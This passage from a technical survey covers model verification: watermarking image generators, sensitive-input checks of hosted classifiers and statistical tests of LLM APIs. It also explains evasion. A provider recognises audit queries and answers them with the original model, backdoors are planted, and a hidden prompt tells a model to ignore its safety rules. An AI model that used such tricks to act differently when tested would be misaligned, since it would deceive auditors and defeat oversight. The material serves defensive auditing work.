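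SPRINT's developers tested it on the same 12 generators that Yao and Juarez used, and it identified the right one for 99.17% of images. Attackers who knew everything about the method except the key succeeded at removal 0.54% of the time and at forgery 0.10% of the time, even though they could change each pixel twice as much as in the earlier study. Attackers who knew only the candidate generators also rarely succeeded, with rates of 1.02% for removal and 0.19% for forgery. A fingerprint can therefore be both highly accurate and resistant to attack, at least in this setting.

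Hiding part of an existing method from the attacker is less effective. When the developers hid about half of the 63 measurements in the method based on frequency statistics, its accuracy fell from 94% to 77%, and attackers who had practised on images from the candidate generators still removed the fingerprint 92% of the time. An attacker can disturb measurements without knowing which ones the verifier uses, if ordinary images reveal roughly the same patterns. SPRINT seems to do better because its networks learn a prediction task that the attacker cannot reproduce without the key.

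### Checking a claimed model version

The developers also tested SPRINT on a problem closer to the hospital's, in which a provider claims to be using one version of an image model but may have substituted a similar one. The test used six versions of StyleGAN2, a GAN, that differed only in the number of training images and in how those images were varied during training.

When all six versions were candidates, SPRINT picked the right one 98.83% of the time, and attackers without the key succeeded less than 1% of the time at both removal and forgery. In a harder test, the verifier trained a network only for the claimed version and never saw the substitutes in advance. The verifier accepted an image as genuine if the prediction error was below a threshold.

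The area under the ROC curve was 99.30% on average. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen genuine image scores better than one chosen randomly from a substitute, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

The verifier still has to choose one threshold. With a threshold set to accept about 95% of genuine images, SPRINT wrongly accepted 2.2% of images from substitutes. Its network predicts the 32 hidden values in four groups of eight, which reduced these errors, since a version that predicted all 32 together wrongly accepted 8.5%. Out of 100 images, a customer would expect SPRINT to accept about 95 if the provider was honest and about two if it had switched versions, so a decision based on many images could be very reliable.

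Most of the mistakes involved a few pairs of versions, especially pairs that differed mainly in the number of training images, so the check is less accurate for those pairs than the average suggests. The developers assumed that a dishonest provider would only substitute a model. They did not test a provider that altered its images to pass the check, or one that recognised test queries and used the approved version only for those.

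### How well the secret would hold up

None of the attackers of SPRINT had access to the detector, so they could not submit an image, see the result and try again. A public checking service would let them do this, and SPRINT's developers did not measure how much it would help.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) measured how much detector feedback helps attackers against text watermarks, which also depend on a secret key. Yes-or-no answers raised the removal success rate of attackers who reworded whole texts by 4 to 11 percentage points, while forgery remained rare, at about 1% or less. Detailed scores helped attackers much more. For one type of watermark, they raised the success rate of small word changes from 1.5% to 72% for removal and from 0.2% to 56% for forgery.

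If SPRINT behaves similarly, its operator should never publish the prediction errors. But the comparison is only suggestive, because rewording removed most of the watermarks without any feedback, so feedback could add little. Attacks on SPRINT start from a success rate of about 1%. Also, the attackers who received yes-or-no answers used them mainly to decide when to stop, and a more persistent attacker might learn more from them.

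Protection also depends on how much of the secret leaks. The table shows the results when SPRINT's developers told attackers some of each generator's 32 hidden positions.

| Positions revealed | Removal (%) | Forgery (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 28.6 | 5.5 |
| 32 | 68.9 | 36.9 |

A small leak does little harm, but anyone who steals the key can calculate all 32 positions. The verifier would then have to choose a new key and retrain every network.

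The experiments used only faces, which could matter a lot for SPRINT. The training photographs were aligned so that eyes and mouths appear in about the same places, which may make the colour at a given position easier to predict. In a more varied set of pictures, the same position could show sky in one and a dog in another.

The developers also tested ordinary edits, which were as gentle as those in the earlier study. With SPRINT, the removal rate stayed below 1.3% for the 12 generators, but resizing raised it to 2.35% for the six StyleGAN2 versions. Those tests returned each picture to its original size. Cropping would be harder to withstand because it moves the pixels, so the verifier would probably check the wrong ones.

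SPRINT also needs a separate network for every candidate generator. This is practical for a company checking a few approved models, but much less practical for an investigator with a picture from an unknown source.

### Who can check a secret test

Suppose a laboratory tells a court that SPRINT traced an image to a particular company's model. The company's lawyers will want to repeat the test, which requires the key. If the laboratory shares the key and it leaks, attackers can use it to fool the detector in future cases. If the laboratory refuses, the court has to trust that it ran the test honestly.

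Duan, Xiang and Zhang (2025), in *PVMark*, describe the same dilemma for text watermarks and propose solving it with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers used in it. They built such proofs for three watermarking schemes, whose tests consist mostly of hashing, comparing and adding. A similar proof for SPRINT would have to cover a neural network's whole calculation, which would probably take much more computing power. Even then, it would show only that the laboratory had followed the procedure, so the court would still need evidence of how often the procedure is wrong.

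Milis and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a company watermarks its text with two keys and publishes one so that anyone can run a basic check. An attacker who uses the public detector as a guide mainly disturbs the public half of the signal, and the company can notice that the two halves no longer agree. In their tests, the strongest forgery method fooled the public detector on almost every text, but the company's private check caught most of the forgeries.

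Any laboratory that can generate images with the candidate models can choose its own key and train its own networks for SPRINT. A court could therefore ask two laboratories to examine the same picture independently, without sharing a key, if the models are still available when the case is heard.

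## Detecting changes to a model with sensitive test inputs

Unlike the investigator, who has only the letter, the hospital can choose what to ask its model. Suppose the hospital has trained an image classifier that sorts chest X-rays into categories, and it pays an outside company to run it. Staff upload an X-ray and receive only one label, without probabilities. The hospital has kept a copy of the original model and wants to know whether the company is still running the same one.

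*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes the main changes that an owner in this position might fear. An attacker could add a backdoor, which makes a model give a wrong answer only when the input contains a secret trigger. In one example, a face-recognition model works normally except that it identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as the same person. An attacker could also retrain a model so that it misreads one kind of input, such as stop signs. Or the hosting company could compress the model to save money. Customers might never notice, since other researchers had shrunk one well-known image classifier to about a fiftieth of its original size with an accuracy loss of only 0.33%.

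The hospital could ask the company for a cryptographic hash of the model file, but a dishonest company could hash the original file while running a different one. The hospital could also test the model with ordinary X-rays, but this might take many queries because all of these changes leave the model's answers to most ordinary X-rays the same.

### Why inputs near a boundary reveal small changes

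The usual test counts how many of the hosted model's answers differ from the original model's stored answers to the same inputs. An unchanged classifier repeats its answers, so in principle one difference proves that something has changed. But different hardware or software may round numbers slightly differently, which could change the label of an input that was almost tied between two classes. An owner may therefore want to see several differences before accusing the company of tampering.

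Inputs that are almost a tie are also the ones most likely to reveal a small change. Suppose a very simple classifier takes two measurements, u and v, and calculates

score = 3u − 2v.

It outputs "healthy" if the score is positive and "ill" if it is negative. On a graph of u against v, the points with a score of zero form a line called the decision boundary, with "healthy" on one side and "ill" on the other. Changing the weight 3 to 2.9 or 3.1 tilts this line slightly. The table shows the effect on three inputs.

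| Input (u, v) | Original score | Score with weight 2.9 | Score with weight 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | 22 | 21 | 23 |
| (4, 5.9) | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| (4, 6.1) | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

The first input is far from the boundary, so its label stays the same. The second changes label when the weight falls, and the third when it rises, so an owner who sends both will notice a change in either direction. *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection* (2024) describes a method that uses such pairs, with one input on each side of the boundary.

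Real classifiers have many classes and often millions of weights, but the same principle applies. *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* (2023) describes a way to move ordinary inputs towards a boundary until they become fragile. It also requires the inputs to look natural, so that a dishonest company cannot tell them from customers' queries. Making inputs that are both fragile and natural-looking has proved difficult.

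### Sensitive-sample fingerprinting

He, Zhang and Lee were the first to design inputs for this purpose. They call their method sensitive-sample fingerprinting (SSF), and the best-known account of it is their 2019 paper, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*. The method looks for an input x that makes this quantity as large as possible:

S(x) = ‖∂f(W, x) / ∂W‖²

Here W is the model's weights, and f(W, x) is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible labels. To calculate S, software works out how quickly each probability changes as each weight changes, squares these rates and adds them up. It then makes many tiny changes to the pixels of an ordinary image, each increasing S, and stops before the image looks noticeably different.

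One input is often not enough to detect a change. For any given image, many of a network's neurons output zero, and changing a weight that multiplies one of those zeros has no effect on the answer. He and colleagues therefore generate a large pool of sensitive inputs and select a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. At each step, they add the input that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

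They tested the method on four modified classifiers. The table shows the percentage of times the test missed each modification when the owner saw only the top label.

| Modification | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in face recognition | 5.93 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stop signs misread as any other sign | 12.26 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Stop signs misread as one chosen sign | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
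| Compression | 48.93 | 15.56 | 4.72 | 0.04 |

To detect the first stop-sign attack at least 99% of the time, an owner would need two sensitive inputs or 83 ordinary images. A single sensitive input missed the backdoor in the face-recognition model 5.93% of the time when the model returned only labels, but 0.21% of the time when it returned probabilities rounded to one decimal place. A hospital that can negotiate its contract would therefore benefit from asking for probabilities as well as labels.

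*FBI* (2022) reports a later outside test in which 20 of these inputs could not distinguish ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into 1,000 categories, from versions that used half-precision numbers or JPEG compression. A method that selected unaltered images needed at most two queries, and failed only when the last layer had been pruned, for five of 35 models. SSF may have failed because it looks for large changes in probability, which do not always change the top label. A fall from 95% to 60% leaves the top label as it was, but a fall from 51% to 49% can change it.

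### What the later methods look for

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) searches for boundaries more directly. It compresses an image with an autoencoder, then alters the compressed version until the classifier gives the reconstructed image a different label. It uses images close to this change in label as test inputs. The search only requires querying the original model, so it works without access to the model's weights. In experiments, the method detected every modification with fewer than ten queries.

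PublicCheck is also meant for customers who do not own the model they use, such as a hospital that rents its classifier. A trusted outside organisation generates a large supply of inputs and gives each customer a few to use once, so that the company running the model cannot learn them and prepare answers.

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, look for places where several boundaries meet. Their method, IBSF, changes an image to maximise

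H = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ,

where yᵢ is the probability of class i and the sum covers the K most likely classes. This is the entropy formula from the TRACE method, applied to labels instead of words. With three or more classes, it pushes their probabilities towards equality.

Inputs where more classes meet should be more sensitive. If K classes are exactly tied and a modification is equally likely to favour any of them, the stored label stays the same with probability 1/K, which is 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. Bai and colleagues prove a related result, assuming that modifications are equally likely to shift the boundary in every direction. Real modifications may not meet this assumption, but the experiments fit the prediction. On small colour photographs, one input detected a subtle targeted attack 35.7% of the time when two classes met and 65.2% when ten did.

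*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) looks for steep boundaries, where the model's output changes especially fast. According to Hoque and colleagues, it makes the scores of the leading classes nearly equal and as large as possible. Large scores help because a 1% change to one class's weights can move a score of 50 by 0.5, but a score of 5 by only 0.05.

*Towards Stricter Black-box Integrity Verification of Deep Neural Network Models* (He, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduced MiSentry. The method starts with a collection of deliberately modified models and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ most from the original's, instead of searching for boundaries. To make the inputs less conspicuous, it keeps the entropy of the model's outputs within a range typical of ordinary images.

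Sensitive inputs are useful for checking integrity, but their sensitivity makes them unsuitable for proving ownership. *CREDIT* (2026) adapted MiSentry to recognise copies trained on the original model's answers. The area under the ROC curve was between 47% and 61% for four kinds of network, where guessing gives 50%.

### When the provider recognises the test

A dishonest provider can defeat all of these methods by keeping a copy of the original model and using it to answer any query that looks like a test. The owner then sees answers that match the original model's perfectly, even though everyone else gets the modified model's answers.

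Developers had considered this danger, but mostly judged the inputs by their appearance. Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues described PublicCheck's queries as indistinguishable from normal queries, and He and colleagues argued that an attacker could hardly tell their images from natural ones. However, a provider can examine a query with software instead of by eye. Bai and colleagues tested a different attack, in which the attacker had 1,000 IBSF inputs and tampered with the model while keeping its labels for those inputs unchanged. The owner's other inputs still detected the tampering almost as often as before, but this attacker did not try to recognise incoming queries.

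Hoque and colleagues show that some risk of recognition is unavoidable. Take a collection of possible modifications, and let s_F be the average probability that a randomly chosen modification changes a sensitive input's label. Let s_G be the same probability for ordinary inputs. The excess sensitivity is

D = s_F − s_G.

A provider can turn this difference into a way of spotting tests. For each query, it picks a modified model at random and compares that model's label with the original's. If the labels differ, it treats the query as a test. This rule catches a share s_F of the sensitive inputs and correctly passes a share 1 − s_G of the ordinary ones. The average of these two shares, called balanced accuracy, is

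(s_F + 1 − s_G) / 2 = (1 + D) / 2.

An ideal observer could use this rule or a better one, so its balanced accuracy is at least (1 + D)/2. If sensitive inputs change label 40% of the time and ordinary inputs 2% of the time, D is 0.38 and an ideal observer can reach at least 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The simple rule in that example would still miss 60% of the sensitive inputs, so the bound is less alarming than it may sound. The practical danger comes from providers that can recognise sensitive inputs much more reliably.

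### How recognition changes the number of queries

The same invented figures show how much recognition costs the owner. If each query has a probability p of revealing a modification and the queries are independent, the chance that n queries all fail to reveal it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of at least one changed label, the owner needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.01.

With ordinary inputs, p is 0.02 and the owner needs 228 queries. With sensitive inputs, p is 0.40 and the owner needs only ten. But suppose the provider recognises 96% of the sensitive inputs and answers them with the original model. Only 4% then reach the changed model, so p falls to 0.40 × 0.04 = 0.016 and the owner needs 286 queries, more than with ordinary inputs.

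More generally, if the provider lets all ordinary inputs through, sensitive inputs lose their advantage once it recognises more than 1 − s_G/s_F of them, which is 95% in this example. This threshold rises as the inputs become more sensitive.

### Five methods against a dishonest provider

Hoque and colleagues tested SSF, PublicCheck, IBSF, SDBF and MiSentry to find out how many sensitive inputs a provider could recognise. They used nine combinations of three network architectures and three image collections, and made 30 modified versions of each model. The modifications included backdoors, light retraining, quantisation and pruning. All the models were image classifiers, so the figures do not apply directly to language-model services.

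In the main experiment, the provider knew which method the owner used, so it could generate its own examples and train a detector on them, but it never saw the owner's actual inputs. The table shows the averages. The last column is the number of queries an owner would need for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels after the provider filtered the queries.

| Inputs | Labels changed, no filtering (%) | Excess sensitivity D | Recognised as tests (%) | Labels changed after filtering (%) | Queries needed |
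|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSF | 13.0 | 0.059 | 99.8 | 0.010 | 151,400 |
| MiSentry | 20.8 | 0.137 | 96.1 | 0.61 | 2,589 |
| PublicCheck | 29.4 | 0.223 | 98.1 | 0.38 | 4,082 |
| IBSF | 45.8 | 0.387 | 99.9 | 0.016 | 96,400 |
| SDBF | 49.4 | 0.423 | 100.0 | at most 0.002 | at least 708,000 |
| Ordinary images | 7.1 | none | 1.2 | 7.0 | 221 |

Without filtering, roughly 30 to 120 sensitive inputs would have been enough, depending on the method. With filtering, even the best of the five methods needed more than ten times as many queries as ordinary images did. The detectors also tended to catch the most sensitive inputs, so the inputs that got through were less useful than the simple multiplication in the invented example implies.

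The provider makes few mistakes, and wrongly treating a customer's query as a test does it little harm, because the customer just gets the original model's answer. A provider that compressed the model to save computing power might still find the trick unattractive, because running the original on every query to look for tests would use up the savings. The threat is probably greater for backdoors, where the attacker wants to control a few particular answers.

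The bound explains only part of these results. SSF has the smallest excess sensitivity, which by itself guarantees an ideal observer a balanced accuracy of only 52.9%, but the detector recognised nearly all SSF inputs. Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from other traces of how each method generates its inputs. Better methods might be able to remove those traces, but the bound applies however well the inputs are made.

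Keeping the choice of method secret helps the owner in some cases. When the provider trained its detectors on the other four methods, it still recognised at least 98% of the inputs from SSF, IBSF and SDBF, but only 54% from PublicCheck and 66% from MiSentry. The owner did best by using PublicCheck when the provider had prepared for MiSentry. The provider then recognised only a quarter of the inputs, and the owner needed 66 queries, compared with 221 using ordinary images. But a provider can prepare for several published methods at once. A detector trained on all five recognised between 91% and 100% of each method's inputs, even though the provider didn't know which method the owner had chosen.

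The figure of 221 for ordinary images is also an average over modifications with very different effects. Quantisation changed the labels of 21% of ordinary images, while light retraining of the last layer changed only 0.24%. An owner would need about 6,500 ordinary images to be 95% sure of seeing ten label changes after such retraining. The same retraining changed the labels of 21% of SDBF's inputs, so an owner would need far fewer of them to detect an accidental change by an honest provider. It changed the labels of only 0.01% of SSF's inputs, a smaller share than for ordinary images.

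### Making the test less conspicuous

One response is to design inputs that look more ordinary to the provider's software, even if they are somewhat less sensitive. Hoque and colleagues first tried this on one ImageNet classifier by narrowing the range of entropy that MiSentry allows. At the widest setting, the provider recognised 95.0% of the inputs, and modifications changed 26.8% of their labels. At the narrowest, the figures fell to 72.4% and 17.6%.

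The owner may do better against this provider with the less sensitive inputs. If recognition and label changes are independent, 4.9% of the inputs at the narrowest setting would both escape recognition and reveal a modification, compared with 1.3% at the widest. Ordinary images would probably still work better than either, since they changed label 7% of the time on average across the nine combinations.

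They then designed a new method, MAZE, which also keeps the network's internal response to each input close to its response to ordinary images. The provider's detector recognised only 60% of the queries, partly because MAZE could not find a suitable modification for 26% of its images and sent them unaltered. The detector recognised 76% of the images that MAZE did modify.

MAZE also lost nearly all of its sensitivity. Its modified images changed label 7.19% of the time, compared with 7.10% for ordinary images, so an owner would need 216 queries instead of about 220 even if the provider did no filtering. If the provider recognised 76% of the modified images, the owner would need more than 900 queries and would do better to send ordinary images.

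An owner could avoid altering images, as the method in *FBI* does, by selecting real images near a boundary. The hospital might choose its tests from the 5% of real X-rays that are hardest for the original classifier. The bound still applies, because hard X-rays differ from average ones and the provider can learn to recognise them. But the tests would contain no traces of artificial changes, so the provider could not separate them from other hard X-rays by looking at the images alone. To avoid detection, it would have to use the original model for all hard X-rays, including those of real patients. Hoque and colleagues did not test this approach, and they note that real providers could also look at the timing of queries or the history of an account. The hospital should therefore mix its tests into normal traffic. Even then, a backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger could leave the answers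 to all the tests unchanged.

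## Testing whether an API serves the claimed language model

Counting changed answers works for an image classifier, but not for a language model, whose answers vary even when the model hasn't changed. A hospital that rents a language model to summarise patients' notes, for example, has to check whether its answers vary in the same way as a reference model's.

### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

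Most of the variation is deliberate. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A token with the score z_i has the probability

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ e^(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. If only two tokens are possible and they score 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score.

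The randomness builds up over a long answer. A model that has a 95% chance of picking its top token at each step has only about an 8% chance of picking it at every step of a 50-token answer.

Even at a temperature of zero, the same model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the result. If a computer rounded to whole numbers after every step, 1,000 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 1,000, but adding the two small numbers first would give 1,001. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

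The order can change because providers process several customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that traced variation between runs on the same hardware to these changes in batch size. Providers may also send successive requests to different hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages.

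Even very short answers can vary when the same question is repeated. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, three times per question, at temperature zero. With a single provider, about 10% of questions got more than one answer. When Bruckner pooled the answers from different providers of the same model, the figure rose to about 15%.

### Comparing two samples of answers

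Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the hospital's problem as a standard one in statistics, which is to decide whether two samples came from the same distribution. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives the answer y to the prompt x, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the API. The null hypothesis is that nothing differs:

P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every test prompt x and every answer y.

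The tester sends the same prompts to both models with the same settings. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that each asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage. They collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each model, each limited to 50 tokens.

Long answers rarely repeat word for word, so counting exact matches would reveal little. Gao and colleagues instead measure the similarity of two answers, k, by comparing them position by position. If every word is one token, "the bank opened in 1972" and "the bank closed in 1972" agree at four positions out of five, so k is 0.8. They then calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

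MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(y, w)].

Here y and y′ are two reference answers to the same prompt, w and w′ are two answers from the API, and E means the average over these pairs. Suppose two reference answers agree at 24% of positions on average, two API answers at 28%, and a reference answer and an API answer at 20%. The MMD is then 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.12. If the two models were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

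This measure compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue van" with equal probability, and another does the same with "red van" and "blue car". Both use "red" half the time in the first position and "car" half the time in the second, so the MMD between them is zero, although they never give the same answer. Other measures avoid this problem, but they needed many more samples to detect most of the changes that Gao and colleagues tried.

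A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 0.12 is more than chance would produce. The tester pools the two sets of answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the MMD for each split. If both sets came from the same model, the real split should look like any random one. The p-value is the share of random splits whose MMD is at least as large as the real one. If 8 splits out of 1,000 reach 0.12, the p-value is 0.008. A tester who reports a mismatch whenever the p-value is below 0.05 has a false positive rate of about 5%.

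Gao and colleagues mostly used a variant that repeatedly draws both groups from the reference model. This variant needs many more reference answers than shuffling, though they found that shuffling had similar power. Power is the probability that a test detects a particular kind of change when it is present, which is the true positive rate for that change.

### Which changes the test detects

The table shows the test's power, in per cent, with 250 answers from each side. The last column gives the false positive rate when Gao and colleagues compared each model with itself.

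| Model | Watermark added | 4-bit quantisation | 8-bit quantisation | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 93 | 79 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 100 | 8 | 5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 97 | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54 | 100 | 100 | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 89 | 30 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The test's median power for the main set of models was 77.4%, but power varied widely between models. The test always detected when 8-bit numbers replaced the full-precision weights of Llama 3 70B. For Gemma 2 9B, it flagged the same change no more often than it flagged an unchanged model. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence for some models than for others, and the hospital can find out how much a pass means for its model only by quantising its own reference copy and running the test on it.

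Gao and colleagues could also detect fine-tuning more than half the time when the model had been trained for a single pass through 1,000 examples. This held even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester doesn't need to guess what the provider trained the model on. A wrong temperature was easier to detect, and the test had a power of at least 97% when the API used 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

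Many APIs return text without showing how the model divided it into tokens, so the tester has to compare characters, which makes the test weaker. Its power to detect the 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B fell from 79% to 30%, but rose to 96% with five times as many answers. The test still detected every replacement with an unrelated model, while its power for swaps within the Llama family was between 53% and 100%.

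### Eleven of 31 commercial endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies. An endpoint is an address at which a company serves a particular model. The companies claimed that each endpoint served one of four Llama models. Meta had published the weights of all four, so the researchers could run their own reference copies.

The researchers tried to give providers the benefit of the doubt. Many people regard 16-bit weights as an acceptable substitute for the 32-bit originals, so an endpoint failed a test only if it differed from both. They set the false positive rate at 1%, repeated each test on ten samples, and flagged an endpoint only if it failed at least half of the repetitions. One audit cost less than a dollar.

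Eleven endpoints still deviated: all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and that the company did not see the results before publication.

These findings are more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to what the same companies serve now, but they show that deviations were common at well-known providers.

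### A test for providers that mix models

A provider could make a substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If a share q of answers comes from the substitute, the MMD shrinks to q² times its value under full substitution. With 10% of requests diverted, an MMD of 0.12 becomes 0.0012, and the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

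Mixed traffic can also arise by accident. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified the cause. They affected 16% of requests to one model at the worst point.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a method that handles mixtures somewhat better. It sends each prompt to the API only once, so the tester can use many more prompts for the same number of API calls. They used 100 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and collected one answer to each from the API and 100 from their own copy of the model.

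The reference model then scores all 101 answers. At each position in an answer, it ranks every possible token by probability, with 1 for the most likely. The score is the average logarithm of the answer's token ranks, so an answer with many unlikely tokens gets a high score. The tester records r, the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the API's answer, and breaks ties at random.

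If the API serves the reference model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the others, so the values of r should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_i)²,

where n is the number of prompts and r_i is the i-th smallest value. With four prompts, perfectly even values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give an ω² of about 0.02. Values of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 give about 0.39, because the API's answers were consistently more surprising than the reference model's.

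Zhu and colleagues compared their test with MMD, allowing each 100 API calls. They varied the share of diverted requests from none to all and averaged each test's power over that range. The table shows this average in per cent. A test that couldn't detect diversion would score about 5, its false positive rate.

| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2 | 21.4 |
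| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 4.9 | 9.0 |

The rank-based test was better at detecting 4-bit versions, though the difference was tiny for Llama. Neither test detected 8-bit versions well. Both worked well when the provider had added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, with the rank-based test averaging between 86% and 90% and MMD between 75% and 82%.

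The main drawback is that the tester must run a genuine copy of the model and see its token probabilities, so the method works only for models with published weights. It also needs 10,000 reference answers for every 100 API calls, although producing them takes only computing time.

### One-word answers as a fingerprint

Bruckner's method needs far less from both sides. People have long known that language models are bad at choosing at random. When asked in English for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, while GPT-4o gave several different numbers, including 37, 42 and 57.

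Bruckner used ten such tasks, including picking a colour, naming a city and flipping a coin, and put each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 40 probes. Bruckner sent each probe to most models 30 times at a temperature of 1, and to the most expensive models 15 times. Each model's table of answer frequencies is its behavioural fingerprint.

To compare two fingerprints, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each probe and averages the results. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

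JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2,

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log p. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Suppose the reference model answers "heads" 90% of the time and "tails" 10%, while the API's answers split 60/40. The average distribution is 75/25. The entropies are 0.469 bits for 90/10, 0.971 for 60/40 and 0.811 for 75/25, so the divergence is

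0.811 − (0.469 + 0.971)/2 ≈ 0.09 bits.

A single coin-flip question can't separate models reliably, but 40 probes together do much better. When Bruckner split one model's answers to a probe into two halves, the median divergence between the halves was 0.075 because the samples were small, compared with 0.489 between different models.

Bruckner tested this with two kinds of trial. Genuine trials compared two halves of one model's answers, and impostor trials compared halves from two different models. A claim passes if the average divergence is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold rejects more genuine models but accepts fewer impostors. With all 40 probes, the two error rates were equal at 7.3%, a figure called the equal error rate. At that threshold, the check would wrongly reject about 12 of the 165 genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors.

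| Types of probe used | Equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 13.2 |
| 8 | 10.6 |
| 16 | 9.5 |
| 32 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 7.3 |

A test with eight types of probe and 15 answers to each needs only 120 requests. Bruckner collected about 326,000 answers for the whole study and paid $34.44, or roughly 21 cents per model. Checking one endpoint with 16 types of probe would cost a few cents at most.

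An error rate of 7.3% is low enough for choosing which endpoints to investigate, but too high to justify an accusation. If one endpoint in 20 served the wrong model, only about 40% of the endpoints that failed the check would actually be serving the wrong model.

The test was also easier than a real audit in some ways. Both halves of a genuine model's answers came from the same period and the same mix of providers. When Bruckner compared different providers of the same model, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The impostors were other models in the study, so the error rate is weak evidence of how well the test would detect a quantised copy of the right model. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before answering, because their one-word answers come from a different process.

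### Questions designed to identify a model

Other methods use unusual queries. According to Bruckner, LLMmap can tell 42 model versions apart by sending eight carefully engineered queries and passing the answers to a trained classifier. TRAP uses a reference model's internals to search for a string of text that makes that model give a particular answer. Other models are unlikely to give the same answer to that string.

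These methods need very few queries, but they mainly identify which model is responding. LLMmap's developers deliberately chose queries whose answers stay stable under small changes to a model. This helps identify Llama behind an unfamiliar name, but a quantised or slightly retrained Llama should still be identified as Llama, so the hospital would miss such changes.

The engineered queries may also be conspicuous, which would make them easy for a dishonest provider to recognise.

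### Watching an endpoint over time

If the hospital has no reference copy, it can still compare an endpoint's current behaviour with its past behaviour. This can reveal when something changed, but it can't show that the endpoint ever served the right model. Because the hospital has to repeat the check for months, each check must be cheap.

Chauvin and colleagues' method, log probability tracking, uses the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely next tokens. The tester repeatedly sends the prompt "x", requests one token, and averages each token's log probability. The tester then uses a permutation test to check whether the averages have shifted since an earlier period. In experiments with small open models, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality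 Testing. However, only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers, returned log probabilities.

Monitoring 189 endpoints for more than four months revealed 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four of them involved models with published weights, whose users might expect the most stability.

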